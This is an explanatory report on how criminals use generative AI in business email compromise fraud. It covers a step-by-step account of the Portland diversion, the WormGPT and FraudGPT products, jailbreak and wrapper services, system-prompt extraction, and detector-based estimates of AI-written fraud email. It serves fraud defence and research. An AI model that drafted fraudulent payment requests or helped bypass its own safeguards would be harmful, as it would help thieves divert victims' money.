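# Generative AI in business email compromise fraud

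## How business email compromise works and what part writing plays in it

Business email compromise (BEC) is fraud in which a criminal poses by email as someone an organisation trusts, such as an executive, a supplier or a colleague, and gets the organisation to send money to the wrong account or hand over data. In the United States, victims can report it to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which publishes yearly totals. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* uses a slightly broader definition that also covers individuals who deal with businesses, and criminals who misuse phone numbers or virtual meetings. Its statistics therefore include families who wire a house deposit to a thief as well as multinationals.

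BEC overlaps with phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to get the recipient to click a link, give up a password or send money. Much phishing goes out in bulk, but a typical BEC request is spear phishing, which is written for one chosen person or organisation using facts about them. Adjei and Ayivor (2025), in *Semantic Superiority vs. Forensic Efficiency*, note that a BEC email may contain no malicious link or attachment and often mimics a company's internal language, so a conventional filter has little to detect.

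A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is an AI system that generates text in response to written instructions. It writes fluently in many languages and can imitate the tone of sample emails. This is useful to criminals because a BEC request consists of little more than text, a sender's address and an account number. They can use ordinary chatbots or products such as WormGPT, which sellers marketed to them. Uplift is the increase in a criminal's success, scale or profit over what was possible without AI. That baseline was already high before ChatGPT. In 2018, criminals took $11 million from a single company, Unatrac, in a case that *An application of cyberpsychology in business email compromise* (2020) reconstructs from an affidavit.

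### The main forms

In executive impersonation, or CEO fraud, the criminal poses as a senior manager and orders an urgent transfer. *Business Email Compromise (BEC) and Cyberpsychology* (2020) describes an early case at the technology company Ubiquiti. On 19 May 2015, a finance employee received an email that seemed to come from an executive. The sender wrote that the company was making an acquisition and that a lawyer from Latham & Watkins, an international law firm, would follow up with payment instructions. A second email the same day pressed for immediate payment, and the employee wired money from the company's Hong Kong account. The emails carried the law firm's electronic signature but came from a generic address unconnected to the firm.

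In supplier invoice fraud, the victim already expects to pay, so the criminal does not need to fake an order from a superior. The criminal poses as a supplier and either sends an invoice or asks the customer to update the bank details for the next one. In a variant that spread in 2026, criminals invent a fee and add real details to make it believable. In June, the planning department of Wayne County, New York, warned towns about emails demanding payment for planning reviews; some named local officials and mentioned real proposals, according to *When Fake Invoices Reach Local Offices* (2026). In July, Gwinnett County, Georgia, gave a similar warning about land-development invoices and wire transfers, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta county raising alarm about fake wire transfer requests* (2026).

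In payroll diversion, which works on a smaller scale, the criminal poses as an employee and asks the payroll office to send the next salary to a new account. Property-purchase fraud resembles invoice fraud, but the victim is often a private buyer making the largest payment of their life. In March 2025 an elderly buyer in Missouri received wire instructions for more than $1.3 million in an email that appeared to come from the title company, which handles the closing of a sale. In August other buyers sent over $449,000 to a thief impersonating their lawyers. Both accounts come from the FBI.

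Criminals can carry out any of these forms of fraud from a fake address or a real one. *A Modular and Adaptive System for Business Email Compromise Detection* (2023) separates impersonation from account compromise, in which the criminal sends the request from an employee's own mailbox. The distinction matters for defence because a message from a hijacked mailbox comes from a genuine address.

### Scale

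IC3 received 24,768 BEC complaints in 2025, with losses of $3,046,598,558. That is about $123,000 per complaint, six times the average across all crimes in the FBI report. BEC made up roughly 2.5% of complaints and 15% of losses, and only investment fraud cost more. Individual losses vary widely, from a diverted pay cheque to the $6.7 million case below.

These are victims' reports, so they omit anything victims didn't report or reported elsewhere. IC3 analysts assign each complaint a single crime type, adjust the loss where appropriate, and remove duplicate losses as far as they can. Failed attempts are far more common than the complaints suggest. According to Nacha's *Business Email Compromise Attempts Rose Sharply in 2025, Report Finds* (2026), 74% of organisations surveyed by the Association for Financial Professionals (AFP), a body for corporate finance staff, had experienced BEC in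 2025. That figure includes organisations that lost no money.

Wire transfers and payments through the US clearing network ACH accounted for 86% of the transactions that BEC complainants reported. *How a 'Quick Favor' Email Can Redirect a Client's Refund* (Carr, 2026) likewise attributes most of the losses to wire transfers. Wires suit criminals because a single payment can carry millions and is hard to reverse, but each one has to pass through at least one bank that can freeze it.

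### One fraud, step by step

In early 2025 a criminal diverted $6.7 million that the city of Portland, Oregon, owed to the builders of a water filtration plant. *How Portland, Ore., Recovered a Stolen $6.7M Payment Meant for MWH-Kiewit*, an article in the construction trade publication ENR, traces the emails using an affidavit and other court papers. Neither ENR nor the prosecutors mention AI, so the case is a useful baseline for asking what a language model could add.

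The criminal first chooses a target. ENR reported no arrests, so how the criminal settled on Portland remains unknown, but the owner, contractors and delays of a $2.1 billion public project are all in the news. A language model could read tender notices and council minutes for hundreds of cities and list the contractors likely to receive large payments, though a patient person with a search engine can do the same for one city.

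Next the criminal has to learn who pays whom, in whose name and by what procedure. Some of this comes from public records, as the Wayne County emails suggest, and the rest from stolen mailboxes. At Unatrac the intruders first sent the chief financial officer a link to a fake Microsoft login page. With the captured password, they found and used the company's invoice templates and logo. A model could search thousands of stolen messages for unpaid invoices in minutes, but the criminal would still have to break into the mailbox first.

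The criminal then gets a sender identity by forging the name or address that the recipient sees, registering a lookalike domain (a web address that resembles the real organisation's), or taking over a real mailbox. Forgery is the most common method. Nacha reports that 85% of organisations in the AFP survey received spoofed emails, and more than half received messages from domains that differed from a real one by a letter or two. In Portland, the impostor posed as a senior proposal manager at MWH, one of the two contractors. According to ENR, the fraud probably began with a breached email system, though the impostor may not have controlled every address he needed. A model can help word the phishing message that steals a password, but better writing does not help the criminal register a domain or get past a login code on the victim's phone.

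Language models change the writing of the request more than any other step in the fraud. In February the impostor asked Portland's accounts payable department to change the contractor's bank details and enclosed a purported confirmation letter from a bank. The FBI notes that chat generators can quickly produce official-sounding emails like this in the name of a company's officers. A criminal with poor English can now send a request that reads like one from an American construction manager, and then send another to a French hospital. But some frauds need almost no prose. The Record's *Cybercriminal scams city of Portland, Ore. for $1.4 million* describes an earlier theft of $1 million from a bridge project, in which the fraudster submitted a change-of-payment request through an online form.

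The Portland request failed at first, however well it was written. Staff sent a security challenge to the contractor's address on file, got no answer, and left the account unchanged. The impostor then wrote to another member of staff and learned that he would have to make the change himself in the city's vendor system, which had gone into service that month. The next day he wrote that something had gone wrong and asked for the password reset link again. The city sent it to what looked like the same address. He used the link to enter the contractor's profile and add a new bank account at Chase.

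A model could have drafted each of those replies in seconds, and it could carry on dozens of exchanges at once, at any hour. That capacity may matter more than polished writing, since a criminal working by hand can keep up with only so many victims. A model could not have answered the security challenge, which went to an address the impostor apparently could not read. It also does not keep the real supplier from noticing. At Unatrac, the intruders dealt with that problem by changing the mailbox settings so that incoming messages were marked as read and moved out of sight.

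To receive the money, a criminal needs a bank account that nobody can trace to him. He usually borrows one from a money mule, a person who receives stolen money and passes it on. Some mules take part knowingly. The account in the Portland case belonged to a New York law firm. *Millions of dollars in Portland city funds redirected in fraud scheme* (Zielinski and Thompson, 2025) reports that the firm produced evidence that it was a victim too. The FBI describes the account's owner as the target of an overpayment scam, in which the victim receives too much money and agrees to forward the surplus. ENR, however, reports that the firm played no part in setting up the account. If the FBI's version is right, the criminal recruited the mule by correspondence, which a language model can also write. A model cannot supply the account, and accounts that can take millions without questions seem to be scarce,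 since the Missouri home buyer's $1.3 million had gone to the same one.

In the last stage, the fraudsters move the money on before anyone objects. In one case, the account's owner had instructions to send $1 million to Hong Kong. In another, a Massachusetts workers' union lost $6.4 million in January 2023 to an email that appeared to come from its investment manager. The Justice Department's *United States Files Forfeiture Action to Recover Over $5M of Funds* describes the later attempt to recover about $5.3 million in proceeds and laundered property. The speed of bank transfers, the banks' checks and the number of available accounts limit this stage, and better writing doesn't ease any of those limits.

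### How Portland got its money back

Portland sent the $6.7 million on 21 March 2025, for settlement on 25 March. On 24 March the impostor wrote again, saying the bank details were wrong and giving a different account. A city attorney believes the impostor may have learned that the first account was under investigation. On 25 March Chase warned Wells Fargo, the city's bank, of possible fraud. The city's treasurer wrote to the controller's office at 2:03 that afternoon, and by 3:22 the deputy controller had asked for a block on the payment. The impostor, apparently unaware of this, phoned ten times from 2 April onwards to ask where the money was.

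ENR attributes the alarm to the last-minute change of account. The FBI's explanation is more persuasive. It says its Recovery Asset Team had already had the account frozen because of the Missouri complaint, so the receiving bank questioned the new wire. *City Recovers $6.7 Million From Scam That Targeted the Water Bureau* (Peel, 2025) reports that city staff had noticed nothing until Wells Fargo called.

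The FBI report describes the outcome as a recall, in which the sending bank asks for the transfer back, and dates the FBI's part to April. But recovery needed a court, and Portland did not have the money back until late August. *United States Files Forfeiture Action to Recover $6.7 Million in Stolen Funds* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Oregon, 2025) records that the money was still in the account on 16 April, when agents seized $6,748,680 under a federal warrant.

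The Recovery Asset Team handled 3,900 incidents in 2025 through what the FBI calls the Financial Fraud Kill Chain, a procedure for asking banks to freeze stolen funds. The team froze $679 million of $1.16 billion, or 58%. That rate includes other frauds besides BEC and only covers cases that reached the team, so it doesn't show how much the average BEC victim recovers. Recovery depends heavily on speed. When hackers stole $1.4 million from Portland in 2022, the city took about a month to detect the theft, and a computer scientist quoted by The Record guessed that the money had long since been scattered across other accounts.

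### Which defences depend on bad writing

For years, advice to staff included checking for spelling mistakes, odd phrasing and a tone that did not fit the sender. Fluent text removes those cues. AFP's *From BEC to Deepfakes* (2026) describes an urgent payment request, perfectly worded and formatted, that an employee received during a meeting. It appeared to come from the employee's boss, but the employee realized it was fake because the boss was sitting in the next chair.

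Checking an email's language was never a strong defence against the better criminals, who copied real invoices and wrote as little as possible. Filters that analyse wording have a similar weakness. When Adjei and Ayivor tested detectors on synthetic fraud emails, the one message that got past their feature-based system at its chosen setting had only four words in its body, too few for the system to judge. Losing poor writing as a warning sign therefore matters most where the criminal used to write badly and the victim had no other check.

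An employee who receives new bank details by email can check them by calling the supplier on a number already on file, never one from the email. The supplier's answer doesn't depend on how well the email was written. Incoming calls don't offer the same assurance, as Portland's ten calls show, and the FBI warns that criminals can clone voices to request payments. *Notice to the Community*, from the City of Mercer Island in Washington State, describes a payment made without confirmation from the real payee. In January 2025 an impostor used a contractor's actual name and title, apparently writing from a legitimate domain, to change a postal address. The city mailed a cheque for $420,350.94 and learned of the fraud only when the contractor asked about the missing payment.

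Sender authentication also doesn't assess how a message is written. Three standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, let a receiving mail server check whether a message comes from the domain it displays. They make it hard to forge a chief executive's exact address. Adjei and Ayivor point out that messages from a lookalike domain can still pass the check because the criminal owns the domain, as can messages from a supplier's hijacked account.

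Banks and finance departments can add controls on the payment itself. The Federal Reserve's *Payments Security* lists dollar limits, restrictions on when users may pay, and review of transactions that nobody has approved in advance. They can also require a second person to release large payments, but this dual approval works only if that person checks something other than the same email and has the power to refuse. Portland lost $1.4 million in 2022 when housing officials paid a transfer that the city treasury had flagged as potentially fraudulent, according to city emails cited in *Before Portland lost $1.4 million in cyber breach* (Ellis, 2022).

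## The tools criminals use, from WormGPT to ordinary chatbots

Criminals who want a language model to write a BEC request can use a mainstream chatbot, run an open model (one that anyone can download) on their own hardware, or buy a product advertised to criminals. Developers train mainstream chatbots to refuse to help with fraud. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply anyway, and since 2023 sellers have offered products that they say save customers from having to find one. WormGPT and FraudGPT became the best known. Researchers who examined them found that WormGPT used an ageing open model and found no proof that FraudGPT worked, though news coverage often presented both as powerful new criminal models.

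### WormGPT

WormGPT's developer announced it on a hacking forum in March 2023 and released it in June, according to Sancho and Ciancaglini's *Hype vs. Reality*, a report for the security company Trend Micro. He charged €100 a month or €550 a year, and €5,000 for a private installation. His advertisements promised fast replies of unlimited length, privacy and no censorship. He also insisted that WormGPT was a customised system and not just a jailbreak for ChatGPT.

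In July 2023 Daniel Kelley, a reformed black-hat hacker working with the email security company SlashNext, wrote that the company's team had gained access to WormGPT. Security Boulevard's *WormGPT* (2023) reproduces his post. Kelley said the tool was based on GPT-J, an open model from 2021, and described a single BEC experiment in which the team told it to write an email pressing an account manager to pay a fraudulent invoice. He called the result "remarkably persuasive" and "strategically cunning".

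The experiment showed that WormGPT existed and would write such an email on request, but not that the email would fool anyone. SlashNext judged the email's persuasiveness itself, and Kelley reported no trial on recipients and no comparison with ChatGPT or an experienced fraudster's email. SlashNext also had a commercial interest in the verdict, and the post ended by offering a demonstration of how its product stops BEC.

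Kelley's description of the model's training came from the seller, who said he had used varied data with an emphasis on malware but would not name the datasets. Even if the seller was telling the truth, training on malware would do little to improve an email about an invoice.

Kelley's verdict spread much further than the details of the test. Warminsky's news report *By criminals, for criminals* put "remarkably persuasive" in its headline. The security company Varonis now hosts the original post. The company's *WormGPT*, updated in October 2025, repeats the result but drops the word "remarkably" and adds no new test.

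WormGPT's developer, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, soon gave a more modest account of the tool. In an interview published on 8 August, he told the journalist Brian Krebs that roughly 200 customers had paid for it (Krebs on Security, 2023). He said that anyone who tested WormGPT would see no difference from other uncensored models or a jailbroken ChatGPT, though he considered his large dataset an advantage. He had also started to block some subjects, including financial crime. He said BEC requests still went through but mostly produced incomplete text.

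He stopped sales the same day and blamed the media attention. Some customers were already unhappy. ITPro's *What is hackbot as a service and are malicious LLMs a risk?* cites a review that dismissed WormGPT as "just an old cheap version of ChatGPT", and other users accused the developer of running a scam. Sancho and Ciancaglini still thought WormGPT was probably the only genuine custom model discussed on that forum. Neither Kelley nor Krebs identified a victim who had lost money to an email written with it.

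### FraudGPT

FraudGPT began circulating on Telegram on 22 July 2023. The security company Netenrich appears to have reported it first. *Netenrich Tracks Emergence of FraudGPT AI Bot that Accelerates Cyberattacks* (Gately, 2023) covered the company's findings on 25 July. SlashNext's inquiry followed a week later. According to Vumetric's *Cybercriminals train AI chatbots for phishing, malware attacks* (2023), SlashNext attributed FraudGPT to a seller who was also developing a bot allegedly based on Bard, Google's chatbot at the time.

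FraudGPT's seller advertised help with spear-phishing emails, software cracking and payment-card fraud. Netenrich reported prices of $200 a month or $1,700 a year. Its researchers wrote that criminals could use the tool to draft emails that would very probably get recipients to click a malicious link, and that this would be useful in BEC. They based this on the seller's promotional material and described no test of their own. Malicious links are also more typical of password-stealing phishing than of the payment request itself.

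Sancho and Ciancaglini found FraudGPT on sale for $90 a month in a Telegram channel, alongside three similar products. The channel's owner claimed more than 3,000 successful users but also said he was only a reseller. By August he had removed all the offers. They searched other forums and found only promotional material and demonstration videos from the seller. They reasoned that a dedicated team would need months to customise even one model, so four at once was implausible. They suspected that the products were wrappers, meaning software that passes a customer's request to someone else's model, and that these sent jailbreak prompts to ChatGPT or Bard through stolen accounts. They could not confirm this because they had no copy to examine.

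Academic researchers don't seem to have obtained a copy of FraudGPT either. For *Malla* (2024), Zilong Lin and colleagues collected 25 listings for criminal AI services from nine underground marketplaces and forums between April and October 2023, and obtained samples of nine services. Their table prices FraudGPT at €90 a month but appears to record no sample of it. None of these investigations included an independent test of the original FraudGPT.

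### Products that reused the names

Criminals kept using the WormGPT name after the original product ended. In 2024, Sancho and Ciancaglini reported in *Surging Hype* that criminal shops were selling "original", "advanced" and "ultimate" versions without explaining how they differed. They could not tell whether any of these continued the Portuguese WormGPT project. They concluded that most criminal language models on the market were either jailbreak services or scams.

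Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, examined two later products that used the WormGPT name, one advertised in October 2024 and the other in February 2025. CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral* reports that both wrote phishing emails on request. Simonovich got the newer product to reveal part of its system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of each customer's message. According to that text, the product ran on Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. A similar analysis traced the older product to Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral AI.

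These products worked, but their ability came from models that legitimate companies had built, which also affects how easily anyone can shut them down. Simonovich told The Record that xAI could in theory recognise the sellers' instructions and cut off their access (*Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*). Mistral can't do the same with Mixtral, because a seller can download the model and run it without the company's involvement.

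In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, Trend Micro researchers Ciancaglini and Sancho reported that at the end of 2025 many services were using the WormGPT name, and thought it very unlikely that any descended from the original. Xanthorox, which costs $300 a month, claims to run an uncensored model on its own infrastructure, but they found signs that it uses mainstream models from providers such as Google. KawaiiGPT, which is free, relies on commercial models including DeepSeek and Gemini. They found no criminal group running a competitive model of its own. Training one costs far more than bypassing the safeguards on someone else's model.

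In 2023 a forum user who had tried Evil-GPT, another supposed rival to WormGPT, reported that it seemed to need an OpenAI access key, so it was probably a wrapper around ChatGPT. Sancho and Ciancaglini agreed with another user that such a tool could still be a bargain at $10 if it came with a working jailbreak and an account that investigators could not link to the buyer.

The FraudGPT name also survives. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes the current product as a basic wrapper around jailbroken commercial models, which buyers use to write scam scripts and spear-phishing messages. Rapid7, a security vendor, calls it a staple of the underground economy but gives no customer numbers or losses to support this. The report has stronger evidence of a trade in stolen accounts for legitimate AI services, reproducing advertisements from a cybercrime forum. A criminal who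 buys such an account can use a mainstream model directly, at the account holder's expense.

A criminal may not need to jailbreak a chatbot to commit BEC fraud. A note telling a customer about new bank details is ordinary business correspondence, and a chatbot usually can't detect that the person requesting it is an impostor.

### What criminals discuss on forums

Most of the evidence so far comes from security companies, which benefit when customers worry about new threats. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) instead examines what members of cybercrime forums tell one another. The study, from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre and two Scottish universities, first appeared in March 2026, and a later version adds data up to July.

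The researchers used CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, spanning more than 15 years. They searched it for AI-related words and found 808,526 threads. After they removed those that began before November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, 97,895 threads remained, up to December 2025. They then used software to group these threads by topic and follow each topic over time. They identified 11 AI-related topics, none of which drew more than 100 threads in any month. WormGPT never appeared in 25 or more threads at a time.

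Those counts probably understate the discussion. When the researchers checked the software against six forum boards devoted to AI, they found it had assigned no topic to 43.7% of the threads, so they relied heavily on reading. Two of them analysed about 3,200 threads, including a random sample of 300 and another 300 sampled across topics. A language model selected the rest. One of the two also read more than 20,000 further discussions. About a fifth of the threads the model picked were irrelevant, and it almost always put the relevant ones in the wrong category.

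Hughes and colleagues use "dark AI" to mean chatbots sold as jailbroken or retrained for crime. Forum members speculated about these products at length and often asked for free access, but said little about using them. Many reviews described them as not particularly useful, and the researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had succeeded with them. After one widely reported product closed, its apparent developers conceded that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Discussion of dark AI declined from early 2024. Hughes and colleagues also cite Dupont, Whelan and Paquette's analysis of 160 forum threads, which likewise found much interest in jailbreaking mainstream tools and little successful use of custom ones.

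Criminals mostly adopted the same products as everyone else. ChatGPT was the most discussed by a wide margin, and from January 2026 many forum members took up Anthropic's Claude, mainly for routine programming. Jailbreaks became harder to find after late 2024 and usually stopped working within a week. Some members turned to open models, which they found slower and weaker. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards make misuse harder, even though determined users get round them. Safeguards may matter less for BEC than for malware. SlashNext got a usable invoice email from a 2021 model, so a short payment request doesn't seem to need the best model available.

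Researchers found the clearest effects in automation and in the messages that open a fraud. Members used models to fill websites with text for advertising revenue, run social media bots and talk to the targets of romance scams. These schemes were often barely profitable before AI and depended on volume. Some members handled more victims at once, while others used AI images and voices to make a smaller number of conversations more convincing. The work still took a lot of human effort. One member said a complicated question could expose a chatbot, and others thought heavy automation was making victims warier.

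BEC is a different business, in which one successful message can bring in millions, and the study has much less evidence on it. Hughes and colleagues list "approach emails" among the main areas of change, but they acknowledge that their data gives little direct insight into corporate fraud, which seems to be the work of more professional groups. The forums they studied are open to anyone, so the data excludes invite-only communities and criminals who communicate privately.

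The authors reply that if AI had transformed cybercrime, they would expect forum members to be selling tools and guides based on it. This is a good argument about beginners, who learn and buy tools in public, but a weaker one about an organised BEC group that already has money mules and invoice templates and would gain nothing by advertising a method that works. The study is strong evidence against the more dramatic claims about WormGPT and similar products, but it can't show how much established BEC groups use ordinary chatbots.

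### What AI companies report

Companies that run mainstream models hold records of requests, so they can see some of the criminal use that forum researchers miss. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers increasingly used AI in the last quarter of 2025 and became more productive in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development. Social engineering means manipulating people into giving up money, access or information. It covers much more than BEC, so the finding doesn't measure how often criminals use AI to divert payments.

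Some of the best-known disclosures concern governments. According to The Record's summary, a June 2025 OpenAI report said that states had used ChatGPT to write malware, produce disinformation and learn about potential targets. In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign by a group with suspected ties to China. According to Ciancaglini and Sancho, the group used Claude for reconnaissance, spear phishing and malicious scripts. A BEC group could also use it for reconnaissance and spear phishing, but Ciancaglini and Sancho caution against assuming that ordinary criminals have the same needs or technical skill as a state-backed group.

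AI companies' records give only a partial view of BEC. A company may see someone ask for a polite email about an overdue invoice, but it usually can't tell from the conversation whether the invoice was real or whether anyone paid it.

### AI assistants in hijacked mailboxes

A criminal who takes over an employee's mailbox may not need to bring a language model. Many companies now provide AI assistants that search, summarise and draft email, and an intruder may get access to one along with the account. Barracuda, which sells email security, presented research on this at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, describes the research as showing how such assistants can speed up BEC. The description does not make clear whether Barracuda staged a demonstration or observed a crime, so it is evidence that criminals could use assistants this way, but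 does not establish that they have stolen money by doing so.

Such an assistant could help the intruder find unpaid invoices faster and then draft a reply that fits the existing conversation. Rapid7 similarly says that an ordinary model can search stolen files for valuable material and details about victims.

Because the assistant belongs to the victim's company, the intruder would not need an account with an AI provider or a product like WormGPT. But the company can restrict what the assistant may search and log its use.

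## How much of the fraud is written by AI

Researchers can't watch a criminal write an email, so they infer whether a language model helped from the wording, traces in the email's code or what victims report. The most careful estimate is that a model wrote at least 14% of the BEC emails that one security company caught in April 2025. Only about 0.5% of BEC complaints to the FBI that year mention AI, while some security vendors have published figures of 40% or more. These figures measure different things, and none of them measures the share of money stolen with AI's help.

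### AI-text detectors

An AI-text detector is a program that estimates whether a large language model (LLM) wrote a text. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) ran three detection methods on hundreds of thousands of emails from February 2022 to April 2025 that Barracuda had identified as malicious. The team came from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda itself.

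Nobody can tell with certainty whether a person or a machine wrote a real criminal email. The researchers therefore assumed that people wrote almost all email before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and used emails from before then to measure how often each detector raised a false alarm. They also generated emails with language models to test how well the detectors recognised AI text.

Detectors make two kinds of error, and both affect the estimate. Suppose a language model wrote a share *p* of the emails. The detector catches a share *s* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the human ones. The share it flags is then:

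*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

If *f* is close to zero, this is roughly *s* × *p*, which can't be larger than *p*. Hao and colleagues used the detector whose positive results were most reliable, and they present its results, about 51% of spam and 14% of BEC emails in April 2025, as minimums. If that detector caught 70% of AI-written BEC emails, for example, the true share would be about 20%.

Without calibration, a detector's false alarms can inflate the count. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages had AI-generated text in August 2026. For the years before ChatGPT, when there was little such text, a detector's raw output was substantially higher than the corrected estimate.

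The 14% is a minimum only for the emails Barracuda caught, and AI may have written a larger or smaller share of those that got past its filters. The estimate also assumes that human scammers still write much as they did in 2022, which may not be true. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared an older phishing collection with 2.9 million emails from June 2025 to June 2026. Messages about the victim's account used to mention mailboxes and servers, and now more often mention photos, files and cloud storage. A good detector may still work on new subject matter, but a false-alarm rate measured on 2022 emails becomes less certain as emails change.

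Short messages cause the opposite problem. Barracuda's *The email Turing Test* (2024), a post about the company's work on a detector, notes that terse emails leave less text to analyse. A BEC request can be two lines long, while a spam advertisement may run to several paragraphs. Barracuda links the slower growth of AI in BEC to the precision these attacks need, but part of the gap between 51% and 14% could arise because the detector misses more AI-written messages when they are short.

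A detector that reads only the body of an email also misses what is in the attachments. Park and colleagues found PDFs in 4.8% of their emails, and in 79% of those emails the PDF contained a request that the message text lacked. Most of these PDFs were fake invoices in the name of companies such as PayPal and told the recipient to phone a number, so they were not typical BEC. But a supplier fraud can also pair a brief cover note with a detailed invoice.

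### Polishing and rewording

Criminals seem to use AI largely to tidy up their writing. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* reports that the emails the detector flagged as AI-generated were more formal and linguistically sophisticated than the human-written ones and had fewer grammatical errors, but conveyed about the same urgency. Hao told Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, that attackers mostly use AI to remove typos and grammatical errors and have not changed their strategies.

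The finding on formality may be partly circular. Barracuda's 2024 post lists verbose and overly formal writing among the signs of AI text, so a detector that responds to style will tend to flag formal emails as AI-written. The finding on urgency is less affected by this problem, and it fits the older frauds, in which criminals already pressed finance staff for immediate payment.

Hao and colleagues also found evidence that attackers use models to produce several versions of one message. Barracuda compares this to A/B testing, in which marketers send different versions of an advertisement to see which works best. The reworded messages Barracuda reproduces are spam, and its BEC example has no variants. Rewording can also help a message get past filters that look for known text, so variants alone don't prove that criminals compare the results.

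A text detector can't show how much a fraud depended on AI. A criminal might ask a model to correct two of his sentences or to invent the entire story. He might also use it to research the company and then write the email himself, in which case the detector would find nothing.

### Newer and broader counts

Park and colleagues have much newer data than Hao and colleagues, but they did not estimate how many of the emails AI wrote, so their study doesn't update the 14%. They used a language model to classify each email by theme, requested action and impersonated organisation. Hao and colleagues saw a steady rise up to April 2025, so the share of AI-written BEC is probably higher now, though by how much is unknown.

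Mimecast, another email security company, also covers ordinary mail in *How ChatGPT Upended Email* (2024, later updated). It trained a detector on 70,000 human-written emails and 17,000 that it had generated with models from five developers, then sampled 2,000 emails a month from January 2022 to March 2025. The detector classified at most 10% of any month's sample as AI-written.

This sample mixes harmless and malicious messages, so the 10% is not an estimate for fraud. If both detectors are roughly right, comparing it with the 14% suggests that BEC criminals were using AI to write email only somewhat more than everyone else in early 2025. But the companies ran different detectors on different customers' mail, so the comparison is loose.

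Mimecast also examined malicious emails it attributed to AI, and treated frequent phrases such as "I hope this message finds you well" as further confirmation. This is weak evidence, because office workers used that greeting long before ChatGPT. A security team that treated it as a warning sign would block many legitimate emails.

### The August 2026 campaign

Traces of AI can also appear in an email's code. Between 3 and 5 August 2026, Microsoft detected a campaign of more than a million emails, 87.7% of them sent to users in the United States. The sender posed as the chief executive or another senior manager of the recipient's company and asked accounts payable to pay nearly $50,000 by ACH.

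The message was short. The supposed executive approved the invoice below and told the recipient to ask for a PDF if they needed one. The fake invoice, placed beneath the signature, was for a yearly subscription to ServiceNow, a business software company. It was detailed, with ServiceNow's logo, itemised charges and the target company's name. Below it, the criminals had added a made-up exchange between the executive and ServiceNow's president about the purchase. They had registered a lookalike ServiceNow domain on 31 July, three days before the first emails went out.

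Microsoft found its signs of AI mainly in the HTML, the code that controls an email's layout. Long comments explained what each part of the template did, sections had structured labels, and the construction was highly uniform. Such comments are common in AI-generated code, and the email's recipients don't see them. Microsoft also mentions long dashes and banners made of equals signs, which are weaker evidence because people use both.

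The emails still had plenty of mistakes:

- The "forwarded" messages had none of the date information that a real forwarded email carries.
- Earlier messages lined up with the left margin, where an email program would normally indent or group them.
- Some subject lines contained errors such as "ACH Parment".
- The sender's displayed name did not match the address.
- In the invented exchange, the executive asked for the invoice to go straight to the payments staff without copying him, yet it arrived from the executive.

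A language model seldom misspells "payment", so a person may have typed that subject line, or someone may have misspelled the word on purpose to avoid a filter. Either a person or a model could have written the contradiction about who should send the invoice.

Microsoft cautions that its indicators suggest generative AI but "do not independently establish the extent" to which AI produced the content. A criminal could have asked a model for an invoice layout and written the rest himself, or bought the template from someone who had used a model. The personal details don't prove that AI was used, because ordinary mail-merge software can insert a company's name and its chief executive's name into a million copies.

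### What victims report to the FBI

The FBI warned the public about AI-assisted fraud before it began counting cases. In December 2024 it issued a notice titled *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud*. Its 2025 report refers readers to that notice and to others on investment clubs, virtual kidnapping and deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, video or audio of real people. Such warnings help people recognize fraud but don't measure how common it is.

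IC3 published its first count of AI-related complaints for 2025. It gave that label to 22,364 complaints of all kinds, with losses of $893 million. Investment fraud made up about 71% of those losses. BEC accounted for 135 of the AI-related complaints and $30,256,592 of the losses, or about 0.5% of all BEC complaints and 1% of the $3.05 billion in total BEC losses.

IC3 gives a complaint the AI label if the information in it refers to AI. It uses the label only for tracking, and its analysts review complaints "as appropriate". The definition does not require anyone to examine the emails or establish that a model wrote them. The count can therefore include complaints from victims who suspected AI without good reason, and miss real cases where the victim never thought of it.

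The label covers cloned voices as well as written messages, and the FBI gives no breakdown, so it is unknown how many of the 135 complaints concern AI-written email. A finance clerk who learns that a phone call from the chief executive was faked has an obvious reason to mention AI, but one who received a well-written email does not.

The AI-labelled BEC cases cost about $224,000 on average, compared with $123,000 for BEC as a whole. There were only 135 AI-labelled cases, so a few large losses could account for the difference. Victims may also be more likely to mention AI after an elaborate fraud, or after an expensive one that led to a proper investigation.

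The breakdown may also undercount BEC cases. The FBI's table of AI-related complaints by crime type adds up to 13,496, which leaves nearly 8,900 of the total without a listed type. The table also lists 803 complaints under phishing and spoofing, and an attempted payment fraud filed there would not also count as BEC.

### Why the two counts differ

If AI had written the emails in 14% of the 24,768 BEC complaints, it would have been involved in about 3,470 of them, almost 26 times the 135 that IC3 labelled as involving AI. Much of the gap most likely exists because victims usually can't tell whether AI was used. The FBI similarly says that many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI may be involved.

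The 3,470 figure is only an illustration, because the two sources cover different populations. Hao and colleagues counted emails that a filter had identified as malicious, many of which probably never fooled anyone. IC3 counts complaints, which people are far more likely to file after losing money. Applying the 14% to complaints assumes that AI-written and human-written emails are equally likely to lead to a complaint.

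The AI share of BEC also depends on whether emails, complaints or losses are counted. The August 2026 campaign sent about 40 times as many emails in three days as IC3 received BEC complaints in all of 2025. If a detector classified the campaign's template as AI-written, that one operation could sharply raise the AI share of a month's BEC emails. It would add very little to the FBI's count unless recipients paid or reported it. A criminal who spends weeks on one company sends only a handful of emails but may cause a loss of several million dollars.

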